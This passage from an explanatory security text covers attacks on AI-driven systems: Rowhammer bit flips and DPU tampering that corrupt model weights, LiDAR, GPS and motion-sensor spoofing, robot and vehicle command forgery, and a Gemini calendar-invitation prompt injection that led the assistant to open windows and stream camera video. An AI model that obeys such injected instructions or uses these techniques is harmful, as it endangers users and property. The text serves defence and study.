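GPUBreach also damaged models without changing their weights, by altering one instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Many models use the same library, so one altered instruction can affect them all.

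### GPUThor and error correction

All earlier attacks failed against ECC because they produced too few flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they produced so few because they activated the row next to the target only as often as each decoy, or at most twice as often. At GPUHammer's rate, that gave roughly 16,700 activations between refreshes, barely more than the 12,300 to 15,800 the cards needed to flip even their weakest cells.

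The team found that targeted refresh on these cards acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not once per interval as earlier work had assumed. They could therefore use a pattern that lasted six intervals and activated the row that mattered 40 times, but each decoy only once. Most of the activations still went to decoys, which kept the chip from identifying that row. They also had to stop the GPU from merging repeated requests for the same row into one activation. They achieved up to 110,000 activations between refreshes.

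| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB on the A6000 | Works with ECC on | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 | No | Did not attempt it |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000 | 45 | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | A6000 | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Yes | Yes, but with ECC on it needs a rare triple flip |

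The flip rates come from the GPUThor paper. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives a figure for GDDRHammer about a third higher, but the difference is small compared with GPUThor's rate. The most vulnerable card, an A5000, had 377,552 flips per GB.

More flips defeat ECC because the number of double flips grows with the square of the total. If *n* flips fall at random among *N* blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

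n² / (2N)

GPUThor infers that the ECC protects memory in 16-byte blocks, so the four banks it hammered on the A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks. GDDRHammer's rate would produce about 380 flips in that space. If flips land at random, the expected number of pairs in the same block is then 0.002. GPUThor produced 57,247 flips, for which the same calculation predicts 49 pairs, and it found 53.

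Those counts come from tests with ECC off. The team then turned it on and hammered four banks of the A6000 again. The card reported 94 errors it could detect but not repair. In one other case, three bits flipped in the same block. The pattern matched that of a single flip somewhere else, so the ECC "corrected" a fourth bit and the program continued with the wrong data.

The team gained root access with both double and triple flips. The triple flip caused no crash, and the GPUBreach method worked even with the IOMMU on. After a double flip, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver shut everything down. Within that time, the team could take over the host in less than 1 millisecond, but only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable cells without crashing the card took about four days.

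The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains root access on all four cards with ECC on. The paper supports this only for the A6000, because the other three were rented and the cloud provider didn't let the team turn ECC on.

### When error correction stops the card

ECC turns most of this tampering into denial of service. When ECC detects a double flip, it can't recover the right value, so the card stops rather than compute with a wrong one. On the A6000, this ends every program on the card, including other users' programs, and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it.

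GPUThor caused about one such error per hour of hammering. If a crash comes after *t* minutes on average and recovery takes *r* minutes, the card is usable for a fraction

t / (t + r)

of the time. With an hour between crashes and 20 minutes for each recovery, that is 60/80, or 75%. Lin and colleagues use 18-minute recoveries and a rate of 23.5 errors per day of hammering, and calculate that the card would lose 22.7% of its time, or about five and a half hours a day. They estimate that an A5000 with ECC would crash every 20 minutes, which would leave it usable half the time.

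Users would lose more than these percentages show, because each crash also discards unfinished work, such as every answer a language model is writing and hours of unsaved training progress.

The attack could also become faster. After each uncorrectable error, the card replaces the faulty row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The A6000 used up the spares in one bank within 18 hours and set a flag that makes it eligible for replacement as defective. After that, the weak cells stayed in use, and the same error could recur after every restart. An attacker who knew the location of these cells would no longer have to search for an hour. If each crash took five minutes to cause, the card would be usable only 20% of the time.

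An operator would probably intervene first. The crash also ends the attacker's program, so the attacker has to regain access to the card each time, and the operator can check who was using it before each failure. Intervening is harder if the attacker keeps opening new accounts or the system restarts failed jobs automatically.

### Writing to memory through the management hardware

Rowhammer attackers can only use memory cells that happen to be weak. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated a more direct method on an NVIDIA computing platform. CNN's report on the research, carried by Scripps News, describes two routes. One is a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that handles networking and other background tasks in a data centre. The other is a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely, even when it is off.

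An attacker with access to the DPU can read and change the machine's memory. Eclypsium altered a model's weights so that the model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

These answers are more worrying than GPUHammer's ruined classifiers because a user could easily believe them. Other research suggests that a selective change can require very few flipped bits. The GPUThor paper cites one study that bypassed language models' safety training with at most 25 flipped bits, and another that planted a backdoor in a neural network with a single flipped bit.

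Eclypsium's attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach the DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used". Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN, found it credible and called the attacks fundamentally the same as others in which a device writes directly to memory. The news report omits the model's name, the number of weights changed and the success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

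Breaking into a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is a realistic first step for an attacker. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how company researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. Cyber Security News notes that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, reportedly the first BMC flaw listed there. Operators can remove much of the risk by keeping management controllers on a separate network.

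### Which machines are at risk

All GPU bit flips so far have been on NVIDIA Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory. GPUThor found no flips on newer GDDR6 cards, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, or an A30 with HBM2, and GPUHammer had earlier found none on an A100. HBM is the stacked memory on data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100. A cloud provider's large language model is therefore more likely to run on hardware that has resisted these attacks than on a card like the A6000.

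This is only moderately reassuring. On the other cards, the GPUThor team hammered 1 GB of memory with patterns that suited Ampere's version of targeted refresh, and a different version may have a different weakness. They did not test HBM3 or GDDR7. Individual cards also vary a lot. The older GPUHammer method produced 658 flips on the team's A5000 and only 19 on its A4500.

Whether GPUBreach works also depends on how users share a card. According to Lin and colleagues, it can work when users take turns on a card or run programs on it at the same time. They list its effect as unknown where hardware divides the card into separate partitions, or where confidential computing isolates a customer's data from the host. It doesn't work on some virtual machines, because they turn off a memory-sharing feature it needs. Someone who rents a whole computer usually controls it already, so taking over the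 host matters most where several users share one.

Small computers like the robot's often use low-power LPDDR memory. Researchers have hammered this memory from ordinary processors and from a graphics unit built into an ARM chip, but none of the five attacks in the table targeted it. An attacker would first have to run code on the robot, and might then find it easier to send commands to the motors than to change the model's weights.

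Nobody appears to have seen a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory. Sims made this point in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* when GDDRHammer appeared, and the later accounts of GPUThor do not describe one either. Criminals have easier options, such as the exposed servers they already hijack. A skilled attacker who changed a few weights might also leave no trace, though repeated crashes would be hard to miss. The GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, which would make the attack available to people who could not have developed it.

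NVIDIA currently advises using ECC and the IOMMU together. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarises the company's notice and warns against treating ECC as a complete solution. It also recommends watching for corrected errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows. This should reveal most hammering, since an attacker has to cause many single flips to get a double one. However, GPUThor found that the corrected-error counter largely stops rising after a few thousand, and ECC records a triple flip as an ordinary corrected error.

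### Checking the weights while the model runs

A digital signature shows that a model file came from its publisher. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking the signature before testing how the model behaves. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes their reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Behavioral testing can't establish which weights are in memory either, and a signature checked at loading can't detect a later change.

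The operator can instead hash the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals and compare the result with the correct value. This need not take much GPU time. An A6000 can read about 768 GB per second, so reading the 26 GB of weights in the 13-billion-parameter OPT model takes about 34 milliseconds, plus the time to compute the hash. Even if the check took a second, running it once a minute would use less than 2% of the GPU's time.

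Such a check would have caught GPUHammer's flips, but only after they happened. If the check ran once a minute on the delivery robot, the detector could produce 600 faulty lists of objects before the check raised an alarm. The check would also miss GPUBreach's altered instruction, because the weights were intact and users can't normally inspect the code in GPU memory. An attacker who controls all of that memory could change the checking program, or restore the correct weights just before each check. A hash can't protect the KV cache, because the cache changes with every token and there is no reference hash to compare it against.

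Hardware attestation makes the starting state of a machine harder to fake. A chip measures the firmware and software as the machine starts and signs the measurements with a key that software can't read. A customer can compare the measurements with the expected values before sending any data. If the measurements cover the management controller, attestation can expose altered firmware there. But the measurements usually describe what the machine loaded, so a bit that flips later doesn't change them.

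Attestation also depends on keeping attackers away from the hardware. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA offer for confidential computing. The attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel and puts a small device between a memory module and its slot. After about three minutes, customers can no longer trust the machine's security assurances. All three companies exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, so a remote customer must rely on the data centre's staff and locks as well as the signed measurements.

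## False and jammed sensor signals

Attestation and hash checks can show that a machine is running the right model, but not that its sensor readings are true. An attacker near the delivery robot can interfere with the sensor *s* or change the world *w* in the earlier formula, action = g(h(s(w))), without touching the model *h* or the computer that runs it.

### Jamming, spoofing and changing the scene

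Jamming overwhelms a sensor so that it produces no useful data, as when a bright light washes out a robot's camera image. Spoofing sends a sensor a false signal that it treats as real, such as an imitation satellite navigation signal that makes a robot calculate that it is on the wrong street.

Someone who puts a patterned sticker on a stop sign is attacking the model rather than the camera. The camera records the sign and sticker accurately, but the model mislabels the image. Better training might correct that error, but it cannot restore an image that the camera never captured.

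### How attackers mislead each sensor

A LiDAR sensor measures distance with laser light. It sends out a pulse, times the echo and calculates

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

A lidar sensor calculates distance from the time its light pulse takes to return, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds becomes a point 30 metres away. The points from a full scan form a point cloud. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that the sensor can't distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while it is waiting. A false pulse that arrives after 100 nanoseconds therefore adds a point at 15 metres.

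To draw a whole object in this way, the attacker has to know where the LiDAR is pointing at each moment, but flooding it with pulses doesn't require this knowledge. If the attacker fires much faster than the LiDAR, nearly every measurement picks up false echoes and the points scatter at random. Researchers usually call this spoofing, although its effect is closer to jamming. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the random points are statistically the same as real ones in the finished point cloud, so software can't simply filter them out.

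Lasers, infrared lamps and other strong lights can blind a camera or add shapes to its picture. Some cameras record infrared light that people can't see. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the signals in wires and circuits, which pick up radio energy as an aerial does. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, also describe an attack that combines sound with a printed patch. The sound blurs the image by disturbing the camera's stabiliser, and the patch misleads the detector only while the image is blurred.

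A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its distance from several satellites by timing their radio signals. The signals are very faint after travelling about 20,000 kilometres, so a small transmitter nearby can drown them out or imitate them. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds changes a measured distance by 30 metres. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signals start aligned with the real ones and gradually overpower them. The attacker can then move the reported position slowly. Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker can often control the position only to within metres.

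Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, usually with a tiny weight on springs. Sound at the weight's resonant frequency, the one at which it vibrates most easily, makes the sensor report motion that isn't happening. Small errors grow because software adds up acceleration to find speed, and speed to find position. A false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, lasting 10 seconds, produces a position error of

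½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5 metres

Drones depend heavily on these readings, and some flight controllers use them 400 times a second to keep the drone stable. However, the attacker has to be close and well aligned, and background noise or the way the sensor is mounted can make the attack fail.

### A laser aimed at a moving car

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported that researchers could reliably place only about 60 false points in a LiDAR scan. Later attacks improved on this but worked only within 15 metres, mostly on stationary targets. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that could attack a car travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

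Aiming was a large part of the problem, since a one-degree error at that distance misses by almost two metres. Software using an ordinary camera failed to find the LiDAR even from 10 metres away. An infrared camera could detect the LiDAR's laser light from more than 100 metres, and a motor kept the attack laser pointed at the LiDAR. The team assumed a straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height.

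Newer LiDARs have two features that make attacks harder. Random timing prevents an attacker from predicting when the LiDAR will fire each pulse. Pulse fingerprinting appears to send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and to reject echoes with the wrong gap. A flood of false pulses can still defeat fingerprinting when two of them match the gap by chance, which is more likely at higher pulse rates. Higher rates also overheat the attack laser, so Sato and colleagues fired it only while the LiDAR was scanning the area they wanted to erase. In indoor tests on two LiDARs with fingerprinting, this removed at least 96% of the points in that area, compared with about 20% for a continuous flood.

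In the road test, a pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack columns are for a car travelling at 60 km/h. The two LiDARs used different detectors.

| Distance | Random timing, no attack | Random timing, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
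| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. Against the LiDAR with random timing alone, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until it was too late to stop. The attack was less reliable against fingerprinting at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker result mainly to their own receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's laser and so did not trigger the attack device.

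The car in this test was not driving itself, so for a full test the team used a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, a popular open-source driving program. Its older LiDAR had neither protection. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car at no more than 5 km/h. In another run at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Autoware's detector only grouped neighbouring points by distance, so these failures did not depend on a weakness in a trained model.

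### From a false reading to a hard stop

A false reading is dangerous only if its effects reach the brakes or the steering. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and traced how errors pass through a vehicle's software. The table summarises the conditions that usually have to hold at each step.

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sensor to perception | The false data creates, hides or shifts an object and outweighs the other sensors |
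| Perception to tracking | The error lasts for several frames and changes as a moving object would |
| Tracking to prediction | The error persists in nearly every frame |
| Prediction to planning | The predicted path conflicts with the vehicle's route in that scene |
| Planning to motion | The supposed danger is close enough to require immediate action |

Sustaining an attack over consecutive frames is difficult. If an attack succeeds in 90% of frames and its failures are independent, it succeeds in six consecutive frames only 53% of the time. A tracker can help the attacker because it keeps an object for a short time after the detector loses it.

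Some errors skip some of these steps. A phantom car detected directly ahead can make the planner brake at once, without prediction. But attackers find it hard to create one within about 5 metres. An object at 5 metres reflects roughly 64 times as many LiDAR points as the same object at 40 metres, so a convincing fake needs far more points over a wider angle. In Sato and colleagues' test at 60 km/h, false points averaged 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres and 410 within 10 metres.

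Zhang and colleagues describe an easier attack that uses a more distant, moving phantom. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and the attacker creates a phantom in the next lane, 45 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. The phantom moves forward at 5 metres per second and drifts towards the car's lane at 1 metre per second. The prediction program calculates that in three seconds the phantom will be in the car's lane, only 15 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second. The planner may brake hard even though no false point has come near the car.

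Zhang and colleagues consider this route feasible with existing techniques, but they worked it out from published results and did not test it on a car. Random timing would make the phantom much harder to draw. The attack also depends on the vehicle's software. Baidu Apollo, for example, uses its neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on the lanes. It may also skip prediction for objects that move too slowly.

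The team tested three related ideas on recorded driving data. In one, changing a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history, which left the predictor with no path for it. In another, shifting the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre made the predictor forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. In the third, delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a detector that combined camera and LiDAR miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

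### Does combining sensors solve the problem?

Most self-driving vehicles use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several kinds of sensor. Fusion defeats many simple attacks. For example, a camera may still detect a pedestrian whom an attacker's laser has erased from the lidar's point cloud. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against fusion. Most published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on vehicles that use fusion.

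The protection that multiple sensors provide depends on how the software handles disagreement between them. If the planner brakes whenever either the camera or the LiDAR reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to make the vehicle stop. If the planner brakes only when both agree, a false obstacle in one sensor has no effect, but jamming one sensor can hide a real person. The planner can give more weight to whichever sensor suits the conditions, but an attacker may then wait until the planner relies on the sensor they can attack.

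Satellite positioning provides a simple example. A common method weights each position estimate by the inverse square of its typical error. With a typical error of *σₛ* for the satellite receiver and *σₗ* for the LiDAR, the satellite reading's weight is

(1/σₛ²) / (1/σₛ² + 1/σₗ²)

If the satellite reading's typical error is 1 metre and the LiDAR's is 0.1 metres, the satellite reading gets about 1% of the weight, and a false shift of 10 metres moves the combined estimate by only 10 centimetres. On a road with few landmarks, the LiDAR's typical error might rise to 1 metre, and the same false signal would then move the estimate by 5 metres. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits such moments and can steer a vehicle off the road even though it combines both sensors.

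An attacker could also try to make the camera and LiDAR report the same false object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this using 400 recorded street scenes. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into each camera image and matching points into the LiDAR data. The detector accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms, or 85.5%.

Khan and Hasan built no attack hardware and copied the phantoms from real objects in other scenes, so they assumed in their simulation that the hardest part of the attack had already worked. On a road, the attacker would have to align both false signals within tens of milliseconds while the vehicle moved. It is also unclear how much the matching pictures contributed. The detector was based on PointPillars, which its developers designed to use only LiDAR points, and the paper attributes a phantom pedestrian in one example to the false points. A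 comparison with false points alone would show whether agreement between the sensors mattered.

### Mirrors that use the LiDAR's own light

Random timing and fingerprinting do not protect against mirrors, because the returning light comes from the LiDAR itself. Suppose a beam hits a mirror 5 metres away, bounces onto a wall 4 metres from the mirror and returns the same way. The LiDAR calculates positions as if light travelled in a straight line, so it reports an object 9 metres away, behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the beams that would have hit it. In both cases the attacker changes only the scene, and the measurement is false before it reaches any model.

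*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects with mirrors that cost about $60. With the test car parked, a mirror placed in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the point cloud at every angle tested. An array of six mirror tiles created a phantom that Autoware's detector labelled as a vehicle with 74% confidence. With only two tiles, the detector reported an unknown object.

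The team then let Autoware drive the car towards the six tiles at 8 km/h, and the car stopped for the phantom at all three mirror angles. At the shallowest angle, the phantom appeared so late that the car braked very sharply. The team produced the rear-end collision it warns about only in a simulator. The car was not driving itself in the tests that hid the cone.

Other attacks mislead a robot about its own position. Many robots estimate their movement by matching each LiDAR scan to the previous one. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a real-world attack in which false laser pulses disrupted this process on a robot during a long journey. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, achieved a similar effect with a motorised mirror. Turning the mirror by an angle Δθ moves a phantom point at distance *r* by

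2r × sin(Δθ)

Turning the mirror by one degree shifts a phantom that appears 20 metres away by about 70 centimetres. The matching software treats part of this shift as the robot's own movement. It rejects points that jump too far between scans, so the mirror has to turn slowly.

In real-world tests on a car LiDAR with fingerprinting, the mirror caused errors of up to 6.03 metres in the estimated position. The team cites 0.29 metres as enough to take a car out of its lane on an urban road, but how far a vehicle would stray depends on its other sensors and its controls. The attacker also has to know the route in advance, which is easy if a delivery robot follows the same pavement every day.

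### Malware waiting inside a sensor

In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) avoided the need for precise aiming by putting malware inside the LiDAR beforehand. The malware stays dormant until the sensor receives a short coded light signal, then adds or deletes points before the data leaves the sensor. Because the light carries only a code, it can reach the sensor by bouncing off a wall. The trigger worked from 90 metres away, and also on a LiDAR on a car passing at about 56 km/h.

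In June 2026, Hallyburton and Pajic reported tests on a deployed military-style vehicle running its normal driving software. Cutting off the LiDAR data made the vehicle stop. Adding false people to the data made it swerve and eventually abandon its route, and deleting a traffic barrel made it drive into the barrel. The vehicle's working cameras did not prevent any of these outcomes. Hallyburton and Pajic could not see how the software combined its sensor data, but they suspect that it gave the LiDAR the most weight for nearby obstacles.

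They demonstrated each outcome once. Engineers from the LiDAR's manufacturer had helped them modify the test unit, so the experiment shows what such malware could do but not how easily an attacker could install it. A dishonest supplier might add it before the manufacturer signs the sensor's software, and the signature would then be valid. Sunlight occasionally triggered the malware by accident, which could alert an operator.

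### What newer sensors and plausibility checks add

Random timing blocks the precise injection that Sato and colleagues used to create a false wall, but it doesn't stop an attacker from flooding the sensor with pulses. Fingerprinting makes flooding harder. The LiDAR chip described in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC* goes further by choosing new random settings for every shot, so an attacker who knows the design still can't predict the correct pulse. Laser power limits how elaborate these codes can become. Sato and colleagues point out that sending twice as many pulses doubles the power, which could endanger people's eyes, and that power spent on authentication reduces the sensor's range.

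Redundant sensors help most when the same attack affects them differently. Some drones carry several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so one sound is unlikely to disturb them all. A second LiDAR elsewhere on the vehicle would receive different reflections from a mirror. Yahia and colleagues found that a thermal camera showed no sign of their phantom car and could pick out the mirror as a cool patch against the road, although hot weather can reduce that contrast. Ordinary cameras are less decisive because they miss real objects at night, so a vehicle can't safely ignore everything that only its LiDAR detects.

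A plausibility check compares readings with what is physically possible. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares the movement estimated from LiDAR scans with the movement recorded by onboard motion sensors. If the scans show a robot sliding two metres sideways but its motion sensors recorded no sideways movement, the scans are probably wrong. The paper reports that this comparison detects laser spoofing and reduces the resulting drift. A slow attack should be harder to detect because small errors in the motion sensors also build up, as in the example where 0.1 metres per second squared became 5 metres in ten seconds.

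These checks can show that sensors disagree without showing which one is wrong. The delivery robot can respond by stopping, which protects pedestrians if the robot has missed an obstacle or misjudged its position. But an attacker who only wants to prevent deliveries then only has to make the sensors disagree, and a cheap mirror beside the pavement could be enough.

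## Actuators, software tools and other systems that act on a model's output

A mirror beside the pavement stops the delivery robot only because the planner turns the model's output into a brake command. If the model only drew boxes on a screen, a person could ignore the mistake. When a program acts on the output, nobody has to approve it first, and the effect may be permanent. If the robot opens a door by mistake, it can close the door again, but a thief may already be inside.

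Acting also creates a loop, because each command changes what the sensors report next. An attacker can interfere with this loop in four ways:

- Someone changes or forges a command on its way to the actuator.
- The actuator carries out the command, but the model receives a false report of the result.
- Hostile text leads the model to misuse a system that it has permission to control.
- Someone keeps the model from issuing any useful command, although the actuators still work.

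### Forged commands, from the Jeep to the humanoid robot

A car's brakes, steering and engine each have a small computer, and a shared set of wires called the CAN bus usually connects them. Every computer on the bus receives every message and acts on those with the right identifier. A standard message contains no proof of who sent it, so a forged brake command works as well as a real one.

Researchers had been injecting such messages since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need physical access to the car. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) answered this objection by remotely controlling some physical functions of an ordinary 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Fortune (2015) reports that their commands went through the entertainment system to the steering, brakes and transmission. The manufacturer recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, according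 to NHTSA (2015), the US road-safety regulator. The Jeep had no driving model, but even a perfect one would not have prevented the attack if its commands had travelled over the same bus.

A sender can protect a command with a tag computed from a secret key, as TLS does, and a counter that stops an attacker from replaying old commands. A classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes of data, which leaves little room for the tag and counter. If engineers shorten the tag to 32 bits, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so an attacker making 1,000 attempts a second would need 50 days on average. The tag doesn't protect commands if the attacker takes over the computer that holds the key.

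*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) studies the Go2, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The owner first uses Bluetooth to give the robot a Wi-Fi password. The robot then opens a faster channel that sends video and accepts motion commands, and the security of this channel depends on the Bluetooth step.

In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a way to take over Unitree robots through their Wi-Fi setup. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the encryption keys were built into the software, and Makris had already published them. The robot accepted anyone who could use the keys to encrypt one fixed word. It then ran, with root access, code hidden in the Wi-Fi name or password. The flaw affected two four-legged and two humanoid models, and an infected robot could attack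 others within Bluetooth range. Unitree said nine days later that it had completed most of the fixes.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that one of the robot's programs didn't check the certificate of the server it connected to. An attacker between the two could pose as the server and change genuine control commands before they reached the robot.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed further flaws in the G1 humanoid. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes one much like the Jeep's, in which a bridge passed control messages from the network into the robot without authenticating the sender. Another attack began over Bluetooth. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its key, and that Unitree's cloud service would decrypt it for any customer, even one who didn't own the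 robot.

The Bluetooth attack gave Laflamme root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. He warned that an intruder could change the movement software, replace the image models and turn off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms. Collision detection offers little protection if an attacker can turn it off from the computer it is meant to supervise. Unitree corrected the ownership check in its cloud service, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed firmware fix for the remaining flaws at the time of disclosure.

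Unitree's record doesn't represent all robots. Researchers often study its products because they are cheap and easy to buy. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, finds that security varies greatly between manufacturers and that many people treat Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark.

### A heater with a false thermometer

An attacker can also leave every command alone and change the report of what it did. Suppose a program keeps 200 litres of water at 60 °C by switching on a 3-kilowatt heater whenever the thermometer reads less than that. If the tank loses no heat, the water warms by

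3,000 watts / (200 kg × 4,186 joules per kg per °C) ≈ 0.0036 °C per second

or about 13 °C an hour. An attacker now replaces the thermometer's signal with a constant 55 °C. The program leaves the heater on, which is the right response to that reading, and water that started at 60 °C begins to boil after about three hours. A log of the program's decisions would show no mistake.

A subtler attacker subtracts 15 degrees from every reading. The heater then switches off when

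true temperature − 15 = 60

so the program holds the water at 75 °C while the display shows a steady 60 °C. The attacker could do this by spoofing the sensor, but could also change the number in the wiring or the software after an accurate measurement.

Comparing the readings with the expected effects of the commands can expose the constant reading, because an hour of heating should have raised it by about 13 °C. This check is less likely to expose the shifted reading, which rises and falls normally. A separate switch with its own sensor that cuts the power at 80 °C would keep the water from boiling in the first attack but would have no effect in the second.

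AI agents are starting to control equipment through similar loops. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is testing a Model Hardware Standard with laboratories and manufacturers. An agent uses simple commands to read or set a value, such as a temperature, and a driver passes the commands to the device. At the University of Washington, an agent watches the progress of a DNA-copying reaction and stops it at the right moment. False readings could make the agent stop the reaction too early or too late. The driver can enforce safety limits, which would block a dangerous temperature setting but wouldn't reveal a false reading.

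If an agent makes a payment but an attacker changes the reply to "failed", the agent may pay again. Ordinary software has the same problem. Programmers can prevent it by giving each payment a unique number, so that the payment service ignores a repeat.

### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

A language model reads its user's instructions and other people's documents as one stream of text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will later read on a user's behalf. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used this method against Google's Gemini assistants in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, testing it only on their own accounts and homes.

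The assistant has a main model that plans tasks and passes them to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Only the main model can start an agent, and each agent's working text stays private. These rules are meant to keep one agent from triggering another, but the main model still has to read what each agent returns. The attack used that opening:

1. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
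2. The user asked about upcoming events, and the calendar agent returned the title to the main model.
3. The instructions told the main model to wait for an ordinary remark from the user, such as a word of thanks.
4. When the user made the remark, the main model called the home agent, which turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights.

The team demonstrated 14 attack scenarios and rated 73% of the threats it analysed as high to critical risk. The rating measures how easy and harmful an attack would be, not how often criminals use it. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks need an ordinary laptop (3), moderate skill (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common action by the user (2). The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". On this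 scale, even switching on someone's lights counts as a high risk, and opening the windows counts as critical, mainly because of the loss of privacy.

The attack also depends on the victim's calendar settings, which may block invitations from strangers. Google responded by adding classifiers to detect hostile instructions, handling web links more strictly and asking users more often to confirm sensitive actions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

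### Why permissions set the size of the harm

The assistant had permission to open the windows, but the person who sent the invitation did not. In effect, anyone who could put text in the calendar could use the permissions of every agent that the main model could call. On Android phones, those permissions extended to other apps. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes how an invitation led the assistant to open Zoom and stream video from the victim's camera.

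Better training can make a model less likely to follow hostile text, but permissions determine what happens when it does. Suppose the delivery robot's language model follows only 1% of hostile notices. If an attacker puts up 100 different notices and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the model can open any of 500 doors at any time, one successful attack lets the attacker into any of the buildings. Limiting the model's permission to the current customer's door, for two minutes after the robot arrives, means the attacker can open only a door that the robot was probably about to open.

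Permissions that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read private email and open web addresses can send a message's contents to a stranger by including them in an address on the stranger's website. An operator therefore has to consider what an agent could do with all its permissions combined.

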